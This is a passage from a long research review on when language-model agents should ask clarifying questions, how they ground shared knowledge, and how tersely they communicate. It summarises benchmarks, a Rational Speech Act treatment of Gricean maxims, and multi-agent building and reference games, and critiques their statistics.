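|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | none |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so their success rates are effectively equal. They differed mainly in that CLARITI asked two fewer questions. CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the loss caused by the missing information.

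The researchers credit much of this to answerability, since success fell to 24.4% when they removed the answerability check from training. The measured scores give this less support. A judge rated only 37% of CLARITI's questions answerable, about the same as GPT-5's. An earlier version of the model, before reinforcement learning, scored slightly higher (38%) but solved only 24.2% of the tasks. It asked half as many questions, so it may have asked too few.

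### Training against a checklist

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, take a more direct approach by giving the trainer a list of what is missing. Their benchmark, AskBench, starts from ordinary exam questions with known answers. A language model removes details from them and records those details as a checklist. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about a patient with chest pain. A second set of questions keeps all the details and adds false claims that the model should correct.

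During training, a judge model compares each message with the checklist.

- Answering before the last turn costs 2 points.
- A question that covers nothing on the checklist costs 0.8.
- A question that covers some of the checklist earns 0.8, and one that covers all of it earns 1.
- On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. Asking yet another question costs 2.

This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 62% on 400 test questions with missing details. The model obtained everything on the checklist before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. It asked a redundant question in 3% of cases.

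Better questioning may not explain the whole gain. The model's accuracy also rose from 65% to 94% on complete medical exam questions, where it had nothing to ask, and a model that improved that much would do better on the shortened questions too. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 57% on the shortened questions while completing the checklist only 12% of the time. Many of the removed details were therefore either unnecessary or easy to guess. A checklist requires a question about every missing detail, even when the rule about expected loss would not.

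The training also made the model worse at answering clear requests without asking questions first. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for agents, it asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The percentages for clear tasks are rough, since they would fit a test with as few as eight such tasks. Still, a drop is to be expected from the rewards, because the model always loses 2 points for answering early and is never rewarded for recognising that it has nothing to ask. CIGAsk does penalise needless questions, though the 26% figure suggests that its penalty was too weak for Qwen.

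### How often agents ask

Without special training, models ask questions much less often than people do. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Omar Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in existing dialogues and found that the models of the time made fewer attempts to check or establish common ground and tended to assume it was already there. Training on human preferences reduced these attempts further, which is consistent with the account of labellers marking down "I don't know". *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) studied real chat logs and found that models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding failures predicted breakdowns later in the conversation.

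Those were conversations, where asking a question takes little effort. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current agents on 48 practical jobs, such as setting directory permissions and compiling a report from access logs. Each job came in a complete version and six deficient ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The study paired five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and the text it sees), and ran each pairing three times on every version of every job, for a total of 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent had to finish the job without breaking any of the constraints in the complete version.

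| What was unclear | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when instructions were complete. When instructions were deficient, agents in three of the four harnesses asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7% of runs, while agents in the fourth, NullClaw, asked in 26.6%. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model, which suggests that developers can change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

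Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they scored that run with the same system's average result on the job with nothing left out. They found that success would rise by 24 points where the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points where constraints were unclear. This is a best case because it assumes that one question gets all the missing information.

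The zero for missing constraints needs careful interpretation. Agents finished 77.5% of these jobs but broke an unstated rule every time. Faulting an agent for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned is harsh, but the result points to a weakness in checking instructions against the maxims. A request that leaves out a prohibition still looks clear, unlike one that leaves out the goal. Nothing in the wording will prompt the agent to ask, so it has to notice the danger in what it is about to do, such as opening a file of passwords.

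Pu and colleagues let agents ask questions. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see which gaps mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, agents always failed 121 and had mixed results on 94. In the other 70, agents reliably worked out the missing information, so asking would have taken time and gained nothing.

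On one of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, five models succeeded in 87 to 100% of the original tasks. When the tasks were missing two pieces of information, the models succeeded in 35 to 44%, which rose to 66 to 81% when they could ask a simulated user questions. These figures are generous because a model needed to succeed in only one of three attempts. Overall, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few.

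Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" can do more harm than leaving the detail out, because the agent makes a confident guess where an obvious gap might have prompted it to ask. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, with missing information worse than ambiguous information in every row of the table. The difference may come from whether anyone answers the agent's questions, since noticing a gap doesn't help an agent that gets no reply. On the estimate that allows for answers, tasks with a missing goal do better than those with an ambiguous one, at 36.6% to 31.6%.

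### Simulated users and real ones

Almost all of this work uses language models to play the human partner, and no person answered a question in any of the training experiments. The models play a user who knows exactly what they want, replies at once, and never loses patience. Researchers simulate users this way because training takes thousands of replies and a fixed user allows a fair comparison between models.

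But models adapt to the user they train with. Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned to ask empty questions from the obliging customer. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replaced GPT-4o, which had played the user, with a much smaller model. In a check of eight cases, the small model's reply matched the user's real meaning only once. CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.677, and it asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions, presumably because asking no longer helped. A real person who answers carelessly or misremembers might have a similar effect on an agent that learned from their replies.

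Simulated users also make the burden of answering questions hard to see. CIGAsk penalises questions about clear requests, but adds no penalty for a third question about an ambiguous one. CLARITI's reward has no penalty per question either. Suppose that solving a programming task saves the user an hour. CLARITI's questions raise the chance of success by 14.4 percentage points, which is worth about 8.6 minutes per task. With three questions, she saves time overall only if she answers them in less than 2.9 minutes each on average. For GPT-5's five questions, the limit is about 1.6 minutes each. Pasting an error message takes less time than that, but writing a small program that reproduces the bug could easily take more.

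People also tire of answering questions. If the first question takes a minute and each later one takes a minute longer than the last, three questions take 6 minutes and five take 15. CLARITI would then still save the user a little time, while GPT-5 would take up more of her time than it saved, although the two solve almost the same number of tasks. Some users would stop answering well before the fifth question.

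Missing information will probably hurt agents' performance in real use too, since it does so across many models and kinds of task, and the effect does not depend on how anyone answers questions. How much asking helps is much less certain. A fair test would let real people ignore a question or say that they don't know, and would measure the time they spend as well as the agent's success. Until someone runs such a test, developers have better reason to train an agent to ask one or two specific questions before a high-stakes step than to train it to ask about every missing detail.

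## A formal account of when an instruction can be acted on

Before an agent decides whether to ask a question, it has to judge whether the message contains enough to act on. The agents described so far relied on a prompt or training for that judgement, but other researchers have tried to define it mathematically. The Rational Speech Act model describes how a listener infers a speaker's meaning from her words, and a theorem from 2026 specifies what a message must contain when the speaker knows things the listener does not.

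### Literal and pragmatic listeners

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act model in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a small game. The players see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model has three calculations, in which s is an object and u is a word.

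- **The literal listener** takes the word at face value: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [u is true of s]. P(s) is how likely the listener thought the object was beforehand, and the bracket is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 if it does not.
- **The speaker** prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the right object with little effort: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)]). C(u) is the cost of saying the word, and the larger α is, the more reliably she picks the best one.
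- **The pragmatic listener** reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s).

Suppose the objects are equally likely, the words take equal effort to say, α is 1, and the speaker says "blue". The word fits two objects, so a literal listener gives each a probability of 50%. A speaker who meant the circle would say "blue" only one time in three, because "circle" would always work and "blue" would work half the time. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because her only alternative, "square", is just as ambiguous. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 60%.

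This puts numbers on Grice's reasoning that if she had meant the circle, she would probably have said so. With α at 4, the probability that she meant the blue square rises to 89%. Background knowledge can still outweigh the inference. With α at 1, a listener who already thought the circle more than 1.5 times as likely as the blue square should choose the circle.

Scontras and colleagues rewrite the speaker's formula as a product to show how the maxims fit in. If all objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the speaker picks a word depends on whether the word is true (quality), how few objects it fits (quantity), and how little effort it takes to say (the part of manner that concerns brevity). Relation has no factor of its own because the game fixes in advance the question the speaker is answering, which is which object she means. In more complex versions of the model, the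 listener also has to infer the question.

The pragmatic listener's advantage depends on the speaker choosing her words cooperatively. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues point out in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence* that if she doesn't, pragmatic reasoning can lead to the wrong interpretation. If she picks a true word at random, "blue" is equally likely to mean the square or the circle, and a listener who always chooses the square will be wrong half the time. An agent faces this risk when its human partner types the first description that comes to mind.

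The game also ends after one word, and only the speaker has private information. Estienne, Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, extend the model to dialogues of several turns in which both partners have private information and choose their words based on the dialogue so far. They report more consistent and collaborative behaviour than with earlier methods, both in reference games and in doctor-patient conversations. The medical conversations came from templates, so it is unclear how well the method would handle the free wording of real conversations.

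### What makes a message actionable

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy ask what a message must contain when each partner holds different private facts and nobody knows the whole solution. Their example is a block-building game from *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026). Three players, the Directors, each see one side of a finished structure. A fourth, the Builder, has to build it from their descriptions. Everyone can see the board, but the Directors cannot show each other their views.

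The theorem treats facts as members of sets.

- φ(u) is the set of facts that the message u asserts.
- φ(d) is the set of facts that follow from the speaker's private information, such as a Director's view.
- φ(w) is the set of facts that are already true of the board.
- R is φ(d) without φ(w), which is what remains to be said.

A message is "fully actionable" if it meets two conditions. The researchers call one of them admissibility:

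φ(u) ⊆ φ(d) and φ(u) ⊈ φ(w)

Everything in the message must be true of the speaker's private facts, and at least one thing in it must not yet be true of the board. The other condition is recoverability:

|φ(u) ∩ φ(d)| / |φ(u) ∪ R| = 1

The vertical bars count the members of a set. The numerator counts the true facts in the message, and the denominator counts everything that is in the message or still needs saying. The ratio reaches 1 only if the message includes every outstanding fact and nothing false, in which case the listener can recover exactly what the speaker had left to convey.

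Suppose a Director's wall still lacks a red, a blue and a green block, and count each block as one fact. The ratio is 1/3 if the Director mentions only the red block and 3/3 if it mentions all three. If it mentions the red block and a yellow one that does not belong there, the ratio falls to 1/4 and the message is no longer admissible.

According to the theorem, a message is fully actionable if and only if it satisfies all four maxims. VanderHoeven and colleagues also predict what happens when a message violates one or more of them.

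| Maxim | Violation | Condition it breaks | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Something in the message is not among the speaker's facts | Admissibility | The move fails |
| Relation | Everything in the message is already true of the board or off the task | Admissibility | The move fails |
| Quantity | The message omits an outstanding fact or adds something outside the speaker's facts | Recoverability | A move is possible but may be wrong |
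| Manner | The message has more than one reading | Recoverability | A move is possible but may be wrong |

The predictions differ because a capable listener can sometimes recover the true content of a muddled message, but no listener can recover true content from a message that has none.

### How much the theorem proves

The proof is short because the appendix defines most of the maxims in nearly the same terms as the conditions. It defines quality as φ(u) ⊆ φ(d), which is the first half of admissibility, and relation as the presence of a fact outside φ(w), which is the second half. It defines quantity as adding nothing outside φ(d) and omitting nothing in R, which is what it takes for the ratio to equal 1. So for these three maxims the theorem restates the definitions. It is still useful as a precise statement of what the researchers mean by cooperation, but only experiments can give an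 independent reason to think that cooperative messages are easier to act on.

The conditions also overlap. If any facts remain to be conveyed, a message with a ratio of 1 contains all of them and nothing false, so it is also admissible. The admissibility condition matters only for messages with a ratio below 1, where it distinguishes false or stale messages from incomplete ones.

Manner is the only maxim with its own definition, which is that a message must have a single reading. The proof counts the facts in every possible reading as part of the message. The extra readings can also be true, although the proof relies on the claim that they will add false facts. Suppose the only two blocks missing from a Director's wall are red ones in opposite corners, and the Director says, "Put a red block in the corner." Each reading is true, and together they cover everything outstanding, so the ratio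 is 1 and the message counts as fully actionable despite its ambiguity. That result is sensible, since the Builder can start with either corner, but it shows that a message can be fully actionable without satisfying the maxim of manner as the appendix defines it. The sets also have no order, so they cannot represent Grice's demand that speakers be orderly.

### Redundant details and partial instructions

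Adding true but redundant details raises the ratio. Suppose the Director whose wall lacks three blocks says, "Put the red block on top of the yellow one", when the yellow block is already on the board and visible from the Director's side. The message now contains two true facts, and the denominator grows from three to four. The ratio rises from 1/3 to 2/4, although the Director has conveyed only one new fact. Two more remarks about blocks already in place would raise it to 4/6. VanderHoeven and colleagues write that padding lowers the ratio, but by padding they mean content outside the speaker's private facts, which already violates quality.

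The researchers allow old information on purpose, because a block already in place can help the Builder find the right spot. But a score that improves with every true remark about the board would be a bad target for training an agent. If the numerator counted only outstanding facts, a helpful landmark would lower the score as much as a useless aside. Whether a detail is redundant depends on what the listener needs to find the right spot, which the sets do not include.

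The treatment of partial instructions matters more in practice. A Director who names only one of three missing blocks violates the maxim of quantity, even though the Builder can place only one block per turn. For the full proof, the appendix removes from R any facts the speaker stated in earlier turns. With this change, if the Director names one block per turn, the ratios are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The three messages are equally useful to the Builder, but only the last counts as fully actionable.

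The researchers treat recoverability as a matter of degree, so a ratio of 1/3 is not a total failure. They also restate the theorem in terms of uncertainty, so that an actionable message is one that changes the listener's beliefs about the world and reduces her uncertainty about the goal. The partial instruction should pass on that definition. If each of the three missing blocks could equally well be one of two colours, naming one colour cuts the possibilities from eight to four. In the proof, the researchers nevertheless claim that a message with too little information does not reduce uncertainty, because some uncertainty remains that a fuller message would have removed. In a later remark in the appendix, they are more careful and claim only that such messages cannot guarantee a reduction.

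People often give partial descriptions on purpose. They then add just enough detail to rule out the remaining alternatives, according to work by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs that *PleaSQLarify* (2026) summarizes. In a recorded game with real Lego blocks, one Director said only "The long" about a disputed point. The Builder held up blocks and asked about colours until another Director confirmed that the bottom one was green, and then removed a block. The removal took about 30 seconds and 23 turns, almost none of which would count as fully actionable.

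A better test is whether the message, together with everything said so far, identifies at least one correct next step. Nath and colleagues asked an LLM judge roughly this question in their study of the game. An agent that demanded full actionability before acting would keep asking its human partner for details it did not need yet.

### Building with private views

VanderHoeven and colleagues tested their predictions with language models in all four roles. The structures are three layers high on a three-by-three grid. A game lasts 20 turns. In each turn the Builder receives three instructions, chooses one, and places a block, removes a block or asks for clarification. Some games start with an empty board, and others with one or two layers or one Director's wall already complete. The main measure is the gain in completion, the rise in the percentage of blocks correctly placed.

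To see how hard the building itself is, the researchers first had a single Builder work without Directors on 20 test structures, with access to all three views. It gained 62 to 64 percentage points, depending on the model, and completed more than 90% of each structure on average. They then brought back the Directors and let everyone see all the views. The gain dropped to 10 points with GPT-4.1-mini in every role and 16 with GPT-5.4-mini. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, gained 13.

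The researchers attribute the drop to noisy communication, which is probably part of the cause. But the lone Builder also had help from a program that knew the finished structure and offered three legal moves at each step, while the Builder in the team had to choose among the Directors' instructions. We would need to test a lone Builder without this help, or a team with it, to know how much of the 50-point difference comes from having to communicate.

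When the researchers hid the views again, the teams gained less, 5.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini in every role and 6.5 with GPT-5.4-mini. The drop from 16 points is clear for GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 10 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the 10-point figure is 4.6. GPT-4.1-mini also played 200 games with private views on other structures, to generate training data, and gained 10.7 points on average. In those games, teams gained 28 points from an empty board but lost 5 when the first two layers were already complete, because they removed correctly placed blocks.

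### A Gricean prompt for the listener

The researchers then tested three prompts for the Builder. The first told it to take each message at face value. The second, based on the maxims, told it to consider which Director had given the most informative description, whether anything was false or misleading, whether the messages were focused on the task, and whether any words were unclear. The third gave no special instructions. In some games the Builder could also use an exploration tool, which interprets each Director's instruction separately and estimates how much the resulting move would advance the structure. The table shows the average gain in completion over 40 games per cell, with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder.

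| Directors | Exploration tool | No special instructions | Literal prompt | Gricean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 5.8 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 1.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

With the older Directors and the tool, the Gricean prompt gave 8.7 points against 5.8 (p about 0.05). With the newer Directors it gave 8.4 against 7.9, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.74). Without the tool, the Gricean prompt gave no significant gain with either model, and average scores were slightly lower than with no special instructions.

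VanderHoeven and colleagues explain this pattern with the Rational Speech Act model. If GPT-5.4-mini already words its messages so that a literal listener will understand them, a pragmatic listener has nothing to add. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the result is weak. The table compares a special prompt with none eight times. If no prompt had any real effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.05 would still be about one in three. The gain of 2.9 points is also small, about two-thirds of a block after 20 turns, since structures of this kind have 21 to 25 blocks. In the grid game, by contrast, adding the maxims and their extra reasoning raised task accuracy by about 20 points.

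The researchers also reworded the prompts and tried them on one structure for each starting position. They report that the trends held. With the tool, the Gricean prompt scored higher than the literal one in the second wording (6.8 points to 4.5) but lower in the third (4.8 to 9.3). Six structures are too few to show that the literal prompt is better, but they do not support a reliable advantage for the Gricean one either.

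The tool had a more consistent effect, raising the average gain in every row and column. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the improvement was significant under all three prompts (p < 0.001). The researchers describe the tool as machinery for pragmatic reasoning because it lets the Builder consider what each instruction would lead to. But estimating progress seems to require some knowledge of the finished structure, which no player is supposed to have. Part of the benefit may therefore come from extra information about the goal rather than from better interpretation of the instructions.

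### Training Directors to give usable instructions

The Gricean prompt changes the listener. To change the speakers, the researchers trained smaller models to act as Directors.

1. GPT-4.1-mini played all four roles in two games on each of 100 structures.
2. For each turn, a program worked out which Director's message the Builder had acted on. It looked for the Director's name in the Builder's confirmation of its move, and otherwise for the message with the most similar wording.
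3. The program paired that message, as the preferred one, with a message from the same turn that the Builder had not followed. This produced 6,201 training samples.
4. The researchers fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred messages. They then continued with one of two preference methods, DPO or IPO, which make the preferred message more probable relative to the rejected one.

The method needs no human labels, but it judges whether a message is usable by whether GPT-4.1-mini followed it. The Builder may have followed a confident but wrong instruction instead of an accurate one, and training would then favour the wrong instruction.

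Even so, the trained models described their walls more accurately. An LLM judge checked whether each message gave the colour, size and layer of a block correctly. On a sample of ten games, the average score of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.57 to 0.85 after fine-tuning, 0.88 with DPO and 0.96 with IPO. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, the model whose messages the Directors had learned to imitate. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.79 at best. The two judges disagreed most about layers, where they gave the IPO model 0.90 and 0.49 respectively.

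More accurate messages did not reliably produce better structures. Most differences between trained and untrained Directors were within the margin of error when GPT-5.4-mini was the Builder. The differences were larger with GPT-4.1-mini, as one would expect if the Directors had learned to suit that particular listener. Fine-tuning alone often made the results slightly worse, and DPO recovered the loss in some conditions. The researchers call DPO's gains fragile and report that the other two methods often interfered with the task. They tested each trained Director only once per structure, so small gains or losses would be hard to detect.

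### Which violations did the most harm

VanderHoeven and colleagues use the same games to rank the maxims by how much harm violating them does. They put quality first, then relation, quantity and manner, which matches the theorem's division between conditions a clever listener cannot get around and conditions it sometimes can. They needed a different measure for each maxim.

| Maxim | What they measured | What they found |
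|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the message gave the block's colour, size and layer correctly | More accurate messages led to more successful moves (p < 0.001) |
| Relation | Whether the Builder followed a Director whose wall was already complete | Success fell from 82% to 65% with GPT-5.4-mini as the Builder, and from 73% to 48% with GPT-4.1-mini |
| Quantity | How long the message was | A small effect with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder and none with GPT-5.4-mini |
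| Manner | Whether one Director gave two instructions in the same turn | Removals succeeded at least 98% of the time either way |

The ranking is by statistical significance, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a higher rank does not necessarily mean a more severe problem. Quality ranks first with a very small p-value, but the correlation between a message's accuracy and the correctness of the resulting move was only 0.06 to 0.07. Following a Director with nothing left to contribute had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate by 17 to 25 percentage points. Its p-values are higher (0.007 and 0.031) because the comparison uses averages for only five Director models.

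The evidence on quantity and manner is weaker still. According to the main text, long messages made the older Builder fail more often, but in the appendix the only significant overall correlation between length and failure for that Builder is −0.07, so longer messages failed slightly less often. As for manner, two clear instructions in one message are not ambiguous in Grice's sense, and a success rate near 100% leaves no room for a harmful effect to show. The tests support the claim that false and irrelevant instructions cause failed moves, but they do not show that ambiguity is harmless, and an agent's developers should not relax their checks for it on this evidence.

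Another drawback of the failure measure is that it counts requests for clarification as failed moves. A Builder that noticed a contradiction and asked about it would score the same as one that tried to put a block in mid-air.

### Better messages in worse teams

The theorem applies to one message at a time, but a Builder with three Directors has to act on their combined messages. Nath and colleagues found that good individual messages did not produce good teamwork. They had 15 models play the Directors, while GPT-4o-mini was always the Builder. It chose among up to five moves known to bring the structure closer to completion. GPT-4o-mini also scored the Directors' private reasoning and their messages from 0 to 1.

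| Average score | Seven proprietary models | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of private reasoning | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Quality of messages | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Progress on the structure | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The proprietary models did better on both measures of communication but generally worse on the task. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, was an exception and made more progress (0.68) than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.29) did worse than Mistral-7B (0.63), a much smaller and older model.

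Nath and colleagues trace the problem to removals. Directors that used their own view well noticed more errors that nobody else could see, and asked the Builder to take blocks away. If three Directors each ask for a different block to be removed, the team can spend its 20 turns on corrections. Removals beyond what the board required accounted for 61% of the variation in progress between models. Adding a measure of how well a Director used its own view improved the prediction very little. These results fit the explanation but do not establish the cause, because the study covered only 15 models and included no experiment that limited removals directly.

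The judge's score for the Directors' combined messages was more informative than its scores for individual messages. The individual scores were nearly the same whether or not the Builder then made one of the recommended moves, but the score for whether the messages together identified a correct move was much lower when the Builder made none of them. Evaluators should therefore check whether the listener could act on the whole exchange, as well as how good each message is. Conflicting corrections are less likely when one agent works with one person, but they could recur if several agents report to the same person.

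### What the games leave out about people

Every player in these experiments was a language model, and LLM judges scored message quality. VanderHoeven and colleagues make no specific claims about cooperation between people and models, and write that their conclusions would need to be tested on real teams of people and AI. A human Builder might handle poor instructions better than GPT-4.1-mini, because she could insist on an answer, as the Builder in the recorded Lego game did. She might also lose patience with three Directors who keep asking her to take apart what she has just built, and stop before turn 20, which the models had no reason to do.

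## How much an agent should say during joint work

Someone working with an agent reads its messages between her own tasks, so every needless sentence takes time from her own work. A detail she needed at the start may be common ground an hour later, so the agent's messages should get shorter as the work goes on.

People working together shorten their descriptions of familiar things without much thought, but language models do this much less. Two colleagues who keep referring to the same odd-looking machine part, for example, may describe it in a full sentence the first time and in one word by the end of the day.

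### People and models on the same tasks

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5 in a game where this shortening is easy to measure. Two players look at the same board of 20 tangrams, abstract shapes with no obvious names. One player sees which piece is the target and describes it, and the other has to find it. A correct guess earns one point and a wrong guess loses two. The players swap roles after each success, and the same pieces keep coming up. The human data came from an existing collection of 42 recorded pairs. The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play with access to all earlier messages and boards.

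| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per successful round | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Tokens per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Informant's words when a piece is first the target | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Informant's words the second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |

People cut their descriptions by 47% the second time a piece came up, while agents cut theirs by less than 4%. A human pair might settle on "the batman", where an agent would write something like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The extra words mostly describe colour, outline and proportions, which the agent works out from the picture each time. These details can help a guesser who has never heard the piece described, but one who has already found it needs much less.

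The figures of 59 and 7 tokens exaggerate the difference, however. The prompt told the guessing agent to explain its choice, whereas a person could just click, and in 31% of the human rounds the guesser has no recorded words. The informants' word counts are a fairer comparison. Agent informants wrote about 2.5 times as much as human informants said on the first mention and 4.5 times as much on the second. Neither group had instructions to be brief.

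Wang and colleagues also report that agents failed more often in later rounds, which they attribute to the agents not building on shared history. A simpler explanation may be that each failure ended its session, so failures could only occur in the last round. Each piece carried a two-letter tag that the informant was not allowed to mention, and the program ended a session as soon as an agent mentioned it. All 45 sessions ended this way and exactly 45 rounds failed, so these may be the same rounds.

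*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of partners who see the same room from different positions, so each has information the other lacks. One partner has to answer a question, such as how many shelves the room contains. To avoid counting a shelf twice, the partners have to work out which ones both can see. University students answered 95.22% of 250 such questions correctly and used about 200 words per conversation, fewer than any model. Pairs of models averaged 438 words and 50% accuracy. The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Pro with reasoning turned on, reached 71.82%.

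The students named several objects in their first messages, found one or two that both could see, and then described everything else in relation to those. They mentioned fewer and fewer new objects as they went on, while the Gemini models kept introducing them. In one published conversation, the agents list a white couch, a black desk, a white desk and a television without settling on a landmark they share. These descriptions may be accurate, but a new object helps the partner only if she can place it relative to something she sees.

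Shorter messages alone would not have made the models as accurate as the students. Across models, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy (correlation 0.37, p = 0.26). When Sikarwar and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash both pictures at once, it scored 78%, compared with 68% for two copies that had to talk. Having to communicate therefore lowered its score by about ten points, but most of the gap between this model and the students would remain without any conversation.

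The models could still have used their words better. In 150 failed conversations of the best model, the most common error (46%) was failing to establish which objects the partners had in common. Models also seldom recovered from mistakes. According to an LLM judge, the students corrected themselves in 79% of the conversations that went wrong, while the best model did so in 28%. An agent should confirm a shared landmark before it describes more objects.

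### Volunteering facts and asking for them

An agent can wait for its partner to ask for information, or it can guess what she needs and volunteer it. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches with a puzzle. Two players sit across a table from each other and sort objects into four bins, but each player can reach only two of them. Each also knows only some of the rules, such as that two particular objects belong in the same bin. On each turn, a player can either move an object, share a rule or ask about an object, so talking uses up turns.

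The researchers fine-tuned small models for four versions of the game, in which agents could share and ask freely, only share, only ask, or do neither. In the "ask only" version, agents could also answer, but only about an object their partner had asked about. The researchers also tested a verifier, a program that screens each proposed action and rejects those that break the game's rules, contradict what the agent knows or repeat information. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 300 new games in which both agents had the same abilities. The last column gives the proportion of messages passing on a rule that were redundant in games without the verifier.

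| What both agents could do | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Redundant sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% | 60% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 82.7% | 1% |
| Share only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 79% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% | no sharing |
| Neither, and no written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% | no sharing |

Agents that volunteered rules had to guess what their partner was missing, and they usually guessed badly. A partner who asks a question names the object they are stuck on, so the agent doesn't have to guess. These results are good evidence for letting requests guide what an agent shares, but the puzzle makes requests unusually easy. Each player can see every object worth asking about and knows that the other holds the missing rules. In ordinary work, people often have no reason to ask, as in the example of the full restaurant.

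Surprisingly, the agents in the last row, which neither communicated nor wrote out their reasoning, did better than any of the others. Peng and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns of play and repeated attempts. They found that these agents misunderstood the rules about as often as the others, but kept trying placements until one worked. That strategy suits a puzzle where a wrong move wastes one turn, but it would be a bad way to decide which customer should receive a refund.

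Success also depended on whether the partners' abilities were compatible. With the verifier, an agent that could share and ask succeeded 89.3% of the time with a partner of the same kind. This fell to 78.7% when the partner could only ask or could not communicate, and to 67.3% when it could only share. The worst pairing, a "share only" agent with an "ask only" agent, succeeded 41.0% of the time. The "ask only" agent could reveal a rule only when asked, and its partner could not ask, so half of the information could not be passed on. A developer could create the same gap by building an agent that answers questions but never volunteers information, then giving it to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

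Thirty people then played 12 games each, three with each version of the agent, without knowing which one they were playing with. All four versions used the verifier, and the silent version was the one without written reasoning.

| What the agent could do | Success with a person | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 92.2% | 19.0 |
| Ask only | 87.8% | 19.1 |
| Share only | 77.8% | 22.1 |
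| Neither | 91.1% | 18.8 |

The first and last rows differ by a single game out of 90, so a developer who looked only at these columns could miss the value of communication. Games with the silent agent had almost twice as many rejected placements (3.64 per game against 1.92). People tried to communicate with it about three times per game although it never replied. They also found it the most confusing of the four agents, and the least confusing was the one that could share and ask. The evidence on confusion is modest (p = 0.045, for one of three questions about the agents), but it agrees with the count of rejected moves.

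The "share only" agent did worst on both measures, and with eight objects it succeeded in 46.7% of games. Peng and colleagues suggest that volunteering information well is harder to learn than asking for it well, because an agent that asks needs to know only what it lacks.

### Rewarding short messages that work

GPT-5's descriptions were long, but in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten its descriptions without collecting any human conversations for the purpose. They used a game in which a speaker describes each of four pictures five times over 20 turns, and a listener picks the one the speaker means.

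1. At each turn, the speaker model writes four different descriptions of the same picture.
2. A second model plays the listener and makes a guess from each description.
3. A program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It marks this one as better than every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. Preference training makes the better descriptions more probable.

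The model learns to shorten its descriptions because the listener also remembers earlier turns, even though this procedure never compares a description with earlier ones. Suppose two of the pictures show dogs. At the start, the listener might identify the right picture from "the brown dog asleep on the sofa" but not from "sofa dog", so the longer description is preferred. By the fourth round, the listener has seen that picture described three times, so "sofa dog" is enough and is preferred because it is shorter.

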